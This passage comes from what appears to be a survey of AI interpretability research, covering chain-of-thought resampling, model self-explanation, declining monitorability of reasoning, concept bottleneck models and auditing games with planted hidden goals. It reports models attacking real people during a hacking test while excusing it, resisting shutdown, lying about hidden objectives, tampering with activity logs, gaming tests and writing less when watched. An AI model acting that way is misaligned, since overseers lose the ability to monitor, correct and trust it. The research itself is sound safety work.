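The team found its hypothesis by reading, but a sentence in a chain of thought can be plausible and still have no effect on the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of each sentence by resampling. They cut the reasoning off just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. The new continuations often begin with a paraphrase of the old sentence, which reveals little about whether it mattered, so the researchers used only those that began with something different in meaning. If *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations that end in answer *a* when the sentence stays, and *q*(*a*) is the share when a different sentence replaces it, then

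importance = Σ *q*(*a*) log(*q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*)), summed over all answers.

The importance is 0 if the sentence makes no difference to the answers. Suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of continuations with the sentence and "20" in the rest, but with a different sentence it answers "19" in 30% and "20" in 70%. The importance is then 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If 60 of the 100 replacements had been paraphrases and the researchers had kept them, the model would have answered "19" in 60% of continuations, and the importance would have been only about 0.10.

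Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to 20 solutions to hard maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Earlier researchers had interrupted a model after each sentence and made it answer at once, and by that measure calculations matter most. Resampling gave more importance to sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about earlier steps, because these often determine which calculations follow.

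In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three, and the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model proposed checking its answer by converting the number to decimal. The share of continuations that ended in the right answer had been falling since sentence 6 and rose sharply there. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 misses the sentence's importance, because the model has chosen a method but not yet done the calculation.

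The researchers compared these results with two measurements inside the network. Some attention heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how much the predictions for later sentences changed. Both measurements correlated only weakly with the resampling results, at about 0.2 on average.

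Resampling can underestimate a sentence's importance, just as ablation can underestimate the importance of an attention head that has backups. If the model would have reached the decimal conversion a few sentences later anyway, sentence 13 would score low even though it led to the answer. Resampling can also take a lot of compute, since an average solution needs 14,400 continuations at 100 per sentence. And it can show that a sentence influenced the answer, but not why the model wrote it.

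### Asking the model to explain itself

A researcher can also ask the model directly about its own workings. This is most useful if the model has privileged access to itself, meaning it can report facts about those workings that an outside observer couldn't infer from the same text. Barez and colleagues list such access among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, and call research based on it introspective interpretability.

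One way to test the hypothesis is to compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions and trained a second on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models on the results of interpretability experiments, such as what a feature responds to or which part of a prompt affected an answer. The models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. Unlike explainers that learn to read another model's activations, these models can use the internal machinery they are describing.

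In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li, Phuong and Tan fine-tuned models to admit factual mistakes when asked. This also made the models much more likely to admit hidden objectives given in their instructions. Questioning them revealed these objectives almost perfectly, whereas the original model lied under the same questioning. An objective that arose by accident during training might be harder for a model to report than one in its instructions, because the model may have no description of it.

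Self-explanations can fail in several ways. A model may *confabulate*, giving a plausible account of something it didn't do. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. An attribution graph showed that one path had instead estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model had probably learned its explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic. Self-reports may also depend on how a researcher words the question, as the answers of activation oracles do. A model with something to hide can also lie, as the original model in *Spilling the Beans* did.

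A security incident in July 2026 shows how far a model's answers can differ from its conduct. During a test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations, read the model's reasoning and asked it about the limits of the task. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its arguments were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

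In the shutdown study, the model's written reasons led to correct predictions about its behaviour, but here the written reasons may have been excuses. A researcher who read only those reasons could have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in simulations as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model writes that nothing in the simulation is real.

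### How long the reasoning will stay readable

Reading a chain of thought works only if the model writes its reasoning down and the written version is faithful. Both conditions were already doubtful in 2025. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

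These results concern old models and hints that were easy to use without thinking. A model that needs many reasoning steps to do something harmful is less able to leave them all out of its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, therefore recommended monitoring chains of thought, but warned that they might not stay informative. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading chains of thought revealed more misbehaviour than watching actions alone, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models still struggled to control what their reasoning contained.

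In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's pre-release tests of new models. Many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. 凤凰网科技's news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems any earlier model had solved this way would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

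Developers, including Anthropic, report the same trend. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning significantly harder to monitor than before, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon's had also become harder to monitor. Some models' reasoning also reflects that it may be read. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that its evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

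The decline seems to come partly from ordinary improvements in models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much a model can do without writing its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predicted text better before fine-tuning could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with text prediction. Developers want better text prediction for its own sake, so they are unlikely to give it up to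 keep the reasoning readable.

*astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI's key evidence of Astra's alignment comes from reading its chain of thought. If Astra can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a chain of thought with no signs of misalignment is weaker evidence than it was for earlier models.

However, the decline is not complete. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning revealed the attempts. The evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. AISI considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

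Developers might also be able to reverse some of the damage to a model's written reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfies a monitor could teach it to hide things, but this method uses no monitor. It made the reasoning easier to monitor in three model organisms, one of which had learned to evade a monitor in earlier training. It also helped with models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. But reasoning can predict an output well and still omit some of the steps that produced it, so the method doesn't guarantee a complete account.

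### Why researchers still start here

Reading and prompting are the first steps under DeepMind's rule of method minimalism because they are quick and can make further work unnecessary. If the team had first looked for a self-preservation circuit in Gemini, it might have spent months explaining a behaviour that a clearer instruction removed. The approach also works on models whose internals researchers cannot access. DeepMind's team could test its explanation on a competitor's models, o3 and o4-mini, but could not have probed or steered them.

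Much of this approach would still work if models stopped writing useful reasoning. Researchers would lose an easy source of hypotheses, but they could get others from a Jacobian lens or a sparse autoencoder and still test them by changing the prompt. A harder problem is that prompt experiments are tests, and models increasingly recognise tests. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release evaluations, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, even consistent responses to prompt changes may not show what it would do in real use.

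## Networks built to compute through named concepts

Researchers use prompt experiments, probes and circuit diagrams to study networks that were trained without a plan for explaining them. Developers can instead design a network so that researchers have less to discover after training. The most direct way is to choose a list of concepts in advance and make the network compute its answer from them.

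### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an old idea that ordinary neural networks had overtaken in accuracy. A *concept bottleneck model* has two stages:

**ĉ** = *g*(**x**),  *ŷ* = *f*(**ĉ**)

The first stage takes an input, such as a photograph, and scores each concept on the list. The second stage predicts the output from those scores alone. A developer can build such a model from an ordinary network by resizing a layer to have one neuron per concept and penalising any difference between each neuron's output and its concept's label.

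Suppose a bird classifier uses three concepts and scores two species as follows:

crow = black + 2 × large
red-winged blackbird = black + 2 × red on the wing

In one photograph, a shadow covers the bird's wing. The first stage gives "black" 0.9, "large" 0.3 and "red on the wing" only 0.2, so the crow scores 1.5 and the blackbird 1.3. A birdwatcher who can make out the red patch changes the value for "red on the wing" to 1. This raises the blackbird's score to 2.9, so the network's answer changes from crow to blackbird.

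A probe on an ordinary classifier might also have indicated "no red on the wing". But the classifier might not have used that information, and it is unclear how to change it without disturbing anything else. In a bottleneck model, the second stage receives only the concept scores, so correcting one shows directly how the answer depends on it.

Koh and colleagues trained such models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They compared three ways of training the second stage.

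| Model | What the second stage learns from | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concept labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | The scores of a finished first stage | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | The scores of a first stage that is still learning | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | 9.3%, using probes |

The bottleneck made the bird classifiers somewhat less accurate. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays with ten medical concepts, bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network, and correcting two concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The bottleneck models also did better at identifying birds when the researchers changed the backgrounds between training and testing, for example by showing every robin against the sky in training and against grass in the test. An ordinary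 network misidentified 63% of these birds and the joint model 48%.

### Leakage

One of the X-ray models got slightly worse when the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true values. They had trained it with much more weight on the final grade than on the concepts, and its scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after. *Leakage* means that concept scores carry information their names don't describe.

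Suppose a classifier has to distinguish wrens from sparrows, and all the birds have brown wings, so the correct value of "brown wings" is always 1. The first stage gives wrens 0.95 and sparrows 0.85. Both scores correctly indicate brown wings, but the second stage can also use them to identify the species, by classifying every bird above 0.9 as a wren. If a user then corrects a sparrow's score from 0.85 to 1, the classifier will label it a wren.

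*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage by comparing how much the score and the true concept each reveal about the answer:

leakage = *I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*),

where *I* is measured in bits. If wrens and sparrows are equally common, the true wing colour reveals 0 bits about the species and the score reveals 1, so the leakage is 1 bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

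Checking the concepts' accuracy won't expose the problem, since every score in the example rounds to the right label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a better test: give the second stage only concepts that should be irrelevant and see whether it still predicts the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts whether someone is male, and its score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team.

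Researchers can also estimate the difference in bits, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its estimate depends on the classifier used. A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much information about the answer leaked in four designs, and reported 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two more flexible ones, and 0.002 for the fourth. The fourth scored lowest because it predicts the answer from the image, so it doesn't need its concepts to carry extra information about the answer.

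The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it. Training the two stages separately also helps, because the second stage isn't trained on the first stage's scores and so can't learn to use a difference between 0.95 and 0.85. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) does the same with text in place of scores. The first stage generates a caption for the image, and a separately trained classifier receives only the caption.

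These remedies can reduce accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, the error rate was about four percentage points higher with independent training than with joint training. Some designs recover accuracy by representing each concept with a list of numbers, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to increase leakage. Others let some information bypass the concepts. Koh and colleagues had considered such a bypass and saw that it would undermine corrections, because the network could still be using information about wing colour from outside the bottleneck.

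Leakage therefore results partly from an incomplete list of concepts. If no concept on the list separates wrens from sparrows, a model can tell them apart only through leakage or by using information that bypasses the list.

Even scores that don't leak may not come from the feature they are named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input the concept scores depended on and found that those parts did not correspond to anything meaningful. This could happen with the bird data because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels. A network could recognise the species first and then predict its usual wing colour.

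### Steerling-8B

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), researchers began with text classification, often using a language model to propose the concepts, and later built concept bottleneck versions of large language models. The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens by filling in blanks, instead of writing one token after another.

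Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company built it. An automated system sorted tags from millions of documents into about 33,000 named concepts, then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. The model also learns about 100,000 concepts that have no names at first. After the last transformer layer, a concept module splits each activation **h** into three parts:

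**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**

Here **k** is the sum of the active named concepts, each multiplied by its strength, **u** is the same for unnamed concepts, and **ε** is whatever remains. If **w** is the output direction for some token, that token's logit is

**k**·**w** + **u**·**w** + **ε**·**w**.

The sum is exact, so a user can see how many points each concept added to the score of a word.

The remainder makes this a much looser bottleneck than the one in the bird classifier. Because **ε** is defined as whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original activation, so the output stage receives everything it would have without the module. The design doesn't force the model to rely on concepts, but training encourages it to, partly by randomly removing some of the remainder.

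*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter version in which every prediction had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two versions in a smaller model and found that dropping the remainder lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from about 36% to 31%. Yet Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks. The remainder may matter more during training than afterwards.

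Guide Labs measures how much of each prediction comes from concepts by adding up the sizes of the three contributions and taking the share from **k** and **u**. This share was 85.1% after the main training, 87.6% after a second stage and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. But the measure counts named and unnamed concepts together. If named concepts contributed 1 point to a logit, unnamed concepts 8 and the remainder 1, the share would be 90%, even though named concepts contributed only 10%. The unnamed share could be large, since each token can use up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones.

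People can understand some of the unnamed concepts by examining them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) found one for British spelling and another for "you" in six languages. But a sparse autoencoder requires the same work of interpretation, which the design was meant to avoid.

A named concept can also leak, meaning that it encodes information its name doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To discourage this, they often replaced the model's own concept scores with the labels during the main training, but they phased this out because users' prompts don't come with labels. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but it then nearly doubled during instruction training, from 1.55 to 2.86 on their scale.

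### Editing Steerling's concepts

If Steerling's concepts work as intended, strengthening one should change what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 concepts. A language model scored the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it read.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
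| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the direction, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The first three rows come from the model after its main training. Adding a direction expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did but produced worse text, and roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength. The team concluded that the model responded poorly because its training had not included such interventions. Named concepts alone had not been enough for reliable control, but the model improved after the second training stage, which included these interventions.

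### What the concepts cost

The table compares Steerling with ordinary models of similar size. The first column of scores averages seven benchmarks before instruction training, and the second averages a different set of six afterwards.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
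| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs emphasises that before instruction training, Steerling comes within about 10% of its rivals' average, although the rivals used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, it is about a quarter below the average of the five models in the table, which all date from 2025 or earlier. These comparisons can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in training data. For instance, Steerling's main training included little mathematics or code.

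Madsen and colleagues have better evidence from smaller models, which they trained on the same data with and without the concept module. Both kinds improved at similar rates with more computing power, so the loss in performance from adding the module seems to stay roughly fixed instead of growing. The comparison is least reliable for the smallest models, where the module makes up as much as 89% of the parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling.

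### The argument for designing interpretability in

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a decision can seriously harm people, they need to know the real reasons for it.
2. An explanation produced afterwards only approximates the model, so it is sometimes wrong. If it were never wrong, people could use the explanation in place of the model.
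3. An interpretable model can often be just as accurate.
4. Developers should therefore build interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

The second premise is true of explanations meant to reproduce a whole model, but a narrower explanation can be useful without replacing the model. For example, DeepMind's account of why Gemini resisted shutdown correctly predicted which instructions would stop it. Designed explanations can also be wrong. Steerling's arithmetic is exact, but a concept's name may not fit it. When Guide Labs showed people the words most typical of 100 concepts, 17% of their responses rated the words as incoherent. Ismail and colleagues describe a way to estimate which words of the prompt activated a concept, but the steps in between stay hidden in the ordinary transformer before the concept module.

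Rudin's third premise is most plausible for data that already consist of meaningful quantities, such as a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Images and text don't come in that form, so somebody has to choose the concepts. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed list of concepts can discard information the task requires. Developers can have a language model write the list and an image model label the data, but *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that the labels are then only as reliable as the model that produced them.

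Choosing concepts in advance is a particular problem for safety, where researchers often want to find something nobody expected. Steerling's named concepts mostly describe what a passage is about. A model's hidden goal would probably appear in the unnamed concepts or the remainder, if it appeared in the concept module at all. The approach suits medicine better, as Koh and colleagues suggest, because doctors already grade arthritis by an agreed list of signs.

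Frontier developers probably would not adopt such a design for now. *From Found to Designed* (2026), which argues for it, acknowledges that language model researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as a design principle. A developer would have to label an enormous training set and commit to the design early, since Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from adding it later. Some problems also appear only at full scale. Near the end of Steerling's main training run, the named and unnamed concepts became entangled, which had not happened in small trials. Guide Labs has not yet tried reinforcement learning, which could put new pressure on the concepts to carry hidden information.

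The extra parameters are less of an obstacle. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept module to make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. This assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, but they hope to expand it to millions.

Barez and colleagues also class weight-sparse transformers as interpretable by design, but these leave researchers a different task. Sparse training limits the network's connections without specifying which concepts it learns, so researchers have to work out what each neuron means, but can then follow the computation step by step. In a concept bottleneck, the concepts are defined in advance, but the steps that produce each one stay hidden, and finding them would still require tracing a circuit. Sparse training also takes far more compute at present, so a developer who only wants to know which concepts affected an answer can find out more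 easily from a concept module, provided that the concept names are accurate.

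## What happens when the approaches are tried on the same task

Most of the methods described so far did well on tests their inventors chose, so their results don't show which method to prefer. Since 2025, researchers have also run contests in which they try different methods on the same model and score the results the same way.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal of exploiting errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Then they trained the model to act on 47 of these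 biases and to hide that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented study. These successes therefore show that auditors can trace odd behaviour to its source in the data, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can find a hidden goal by studying the model alone.

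People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced them with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and look at sparse autoencoder features. The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first guess, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers also used this game to develop it. The autoencoder helped only if its training text included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for them.

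In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that advantage. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences, on generic text without the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data identified the hidden goal in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

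In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and read that this was a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected chocolate to the other habits. The NLA helped agents find the reason for the habits, but it didn't help them find significantly more habits. The 12% to 15% rate can't be compared with the earlier 13% because the auditor and its tools were different.

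Searching the training data could also work well without any interpretability tool. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents did worse when they could also search the fine-tuning data, because they assumed the problem had started there and spent most of their time on it.

### AuditBench

A single planted goal might suit a particular tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models to audit. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They also used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess.

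An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives some of the results. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus prefilling, having the model write the user's turn, or having it continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
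| The same three techniques, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. The five tools that did, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

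Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without the agent, and found that tools that produced good evidence often didn't help the agent win. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give several reasons for it. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. Models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code.

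A low score may therefore be due more to the agent than to the tool, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. Some gains were also well above average. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, autoencoder features raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but activation oracles raised it to 14 and two of the prompting tools to 15.

### Steering and detecting named concepts

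In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods when the researcher names the concept first, unlike an auditor, who doesn't know what she is looking for. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the labels of public sparse autoencoder features. They had a language model write examples of each concept, and provided 144 training texts per concept, half containing the concept and half not.

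The first task was to detect the concept in new text. The second was to make the model include the concept while it followed an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on the concept (*a*), on following the instruction (*b*) and on fluency (*c*). The overall score was

3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*),

or 0 if any rating was 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while a response that expresses the concept perfectly in garbled text gets nothing. The table shows average scores. For detection, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

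| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| A direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
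| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Simple supervised directions detected concepts best, and prompting steered best. The methods ranked quite differently on the two tasks. A linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the autoencoder features. Using the training texts to choose a feature made autoencoders much better at detection but no better at steering. A program that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so many of the concepts must have been obvious from the wording. A high detection score is therefore little evidence of insight into the network.

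A stricter test is whether a probe still works on data unlike its training examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes built on autoencoder features did not generalise better than plain ones. These features might have helped because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that bad labels partly caused the autoencoders' poor results. The labels came from an automated system that often described particular words instead of broader ideas. A feature with the wrong label was tested on a concept it didn't represent, while the supervised methods learned the concept from examples.

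Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found better labels by matching features to the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a feature was active mostly in posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it "baseball". They then steered Gemma 2 9B with the features that matched best. On several of the sites, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting.

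This changes the ranking less than it seems to, because Jørgensen and Hansen reused LoRA's old score instead of training LoRA on their new concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them than on the old ones. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected concepts for which the autoencoder had a well-matched feature. The result shows that some autoencoder features steer much better than *AxBench* suggested, but a developer who needs a particular concept may find no good feature for it.

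Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair competitor, because developers train models to follow prompts. This unfairness doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control a model. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and see its main value in research, where it can be used to test whether a feature's label is right.

### Locating computations

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) separately scores methods that find circuits and methods that find where a network stores a variable from a hypothesised algorithm. The tasks include the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions.

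A circuit-finding method ranks the connections in a network by importance. The researchers keep a share of them, from 0.1% to 100%, and replace the others with their values from an altered input. For each size they calculate

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* is the gap between the logits of the original answer and the altered one, and "nothing" means that every connection has been replaced. If the gap is 4 for the whole model, 0 for nothing and 3 for a circuit, then *f* = 0.75.

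Circuit researchers had often mixed up two goals, finding a circuit that does the task well and finding one that behaves like the model, so Mueller and colleagues use a separate score for each. The performance score is the average of *f* over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The distance score is the average absolute difference between *f* and 1, and lower is better. A circuit with a gap of 5 has *f* = 1.25, which raises the performance score but also counts as a difference of 0.25 in the distance score. A circuit in GPT-2 small could outperform the full model in this way if it left out the negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right name.

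The best method overall estimates each connection's effect from gradients computed at several steps between the original and the altered input. On the task with Mary and John, its distance score in GPT-2 small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. Testing each connection directly should be more accurate, and it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small, but it scored 0.49 in a Qwen model. This method is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on only a few examples, which may explain the poor result in Qwen. It also tests connections one at a time, and removing many at once can have a different effect, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small show.

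Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations, was the best method for locating variables. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers looked for the variable that holds the answer to an easy science question. Swapping its value had the predicted effect 88% of the time when they located it with a learned rotation, 82% with selected neurons and 70% with selected autoencoder features.

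The results for addition are harder to interpret. The hypothesised variable recorded whether to carry a 1, and no method averaged more than 54% in either model tested. The methods may have missed the variable, or the models may add without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do.

A public contest later in 2025 improved on several of these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that combining four circuit-finding methods raised the performance score on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. A score that high means the circuits greatly exaggerate the model's behaviour. Another entry, which discarded connections that switched between helpful and harmful across samples, did especially well on the distance score. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on which score is used.

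In the same contest, more flexible maps were better at locating facts about cities in Llama 3.1 8B, raising the success rate for a city's continent from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that, as Sutter and colleagues had proved, a flexible map can find a variable the model doesn't use, so the gain needs further checks before it counts as progress.

### Planted and natural flaws

Auditing games need a known answer, so researchers have to plant a behaviour in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, since narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces. Their results depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. Raw text completion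 worked best on models trained on documents, probably because it resembles their training.

It also matters whether a model conceals its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI agent worked together to audit five models. They caught all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

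Some planted flaws may instead be harder to find than natural ones, because a model that picked up a habit by accident has usually not been trained to deny it. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw most resembles the flaws of future models, so a tool that works on several kinds is a safer choice than one that does very well on a single kind.

### Whether someone names the target first

Simple directions did well in *AxBench* partly because the researchers had already named each concept and collected examples of it. An auditor can't do that for a goal she doesn't suspect. Supporters of sparse autoencoders often recommend using them for discovery instead.

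The auditing games provide little support for that recommendation. Autoencoders trained on generic text didn't reliably help in the 2026 game, and in *AuditBench* they helped little with any type of model. NLAs, which also don't require specifying a concept in advance, did better in the one game that tested both. An autoencoder may have no feature for a concept that was rare in its training text, but an NLA can describe the concept in a sentence.

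### Usefulness and understanding

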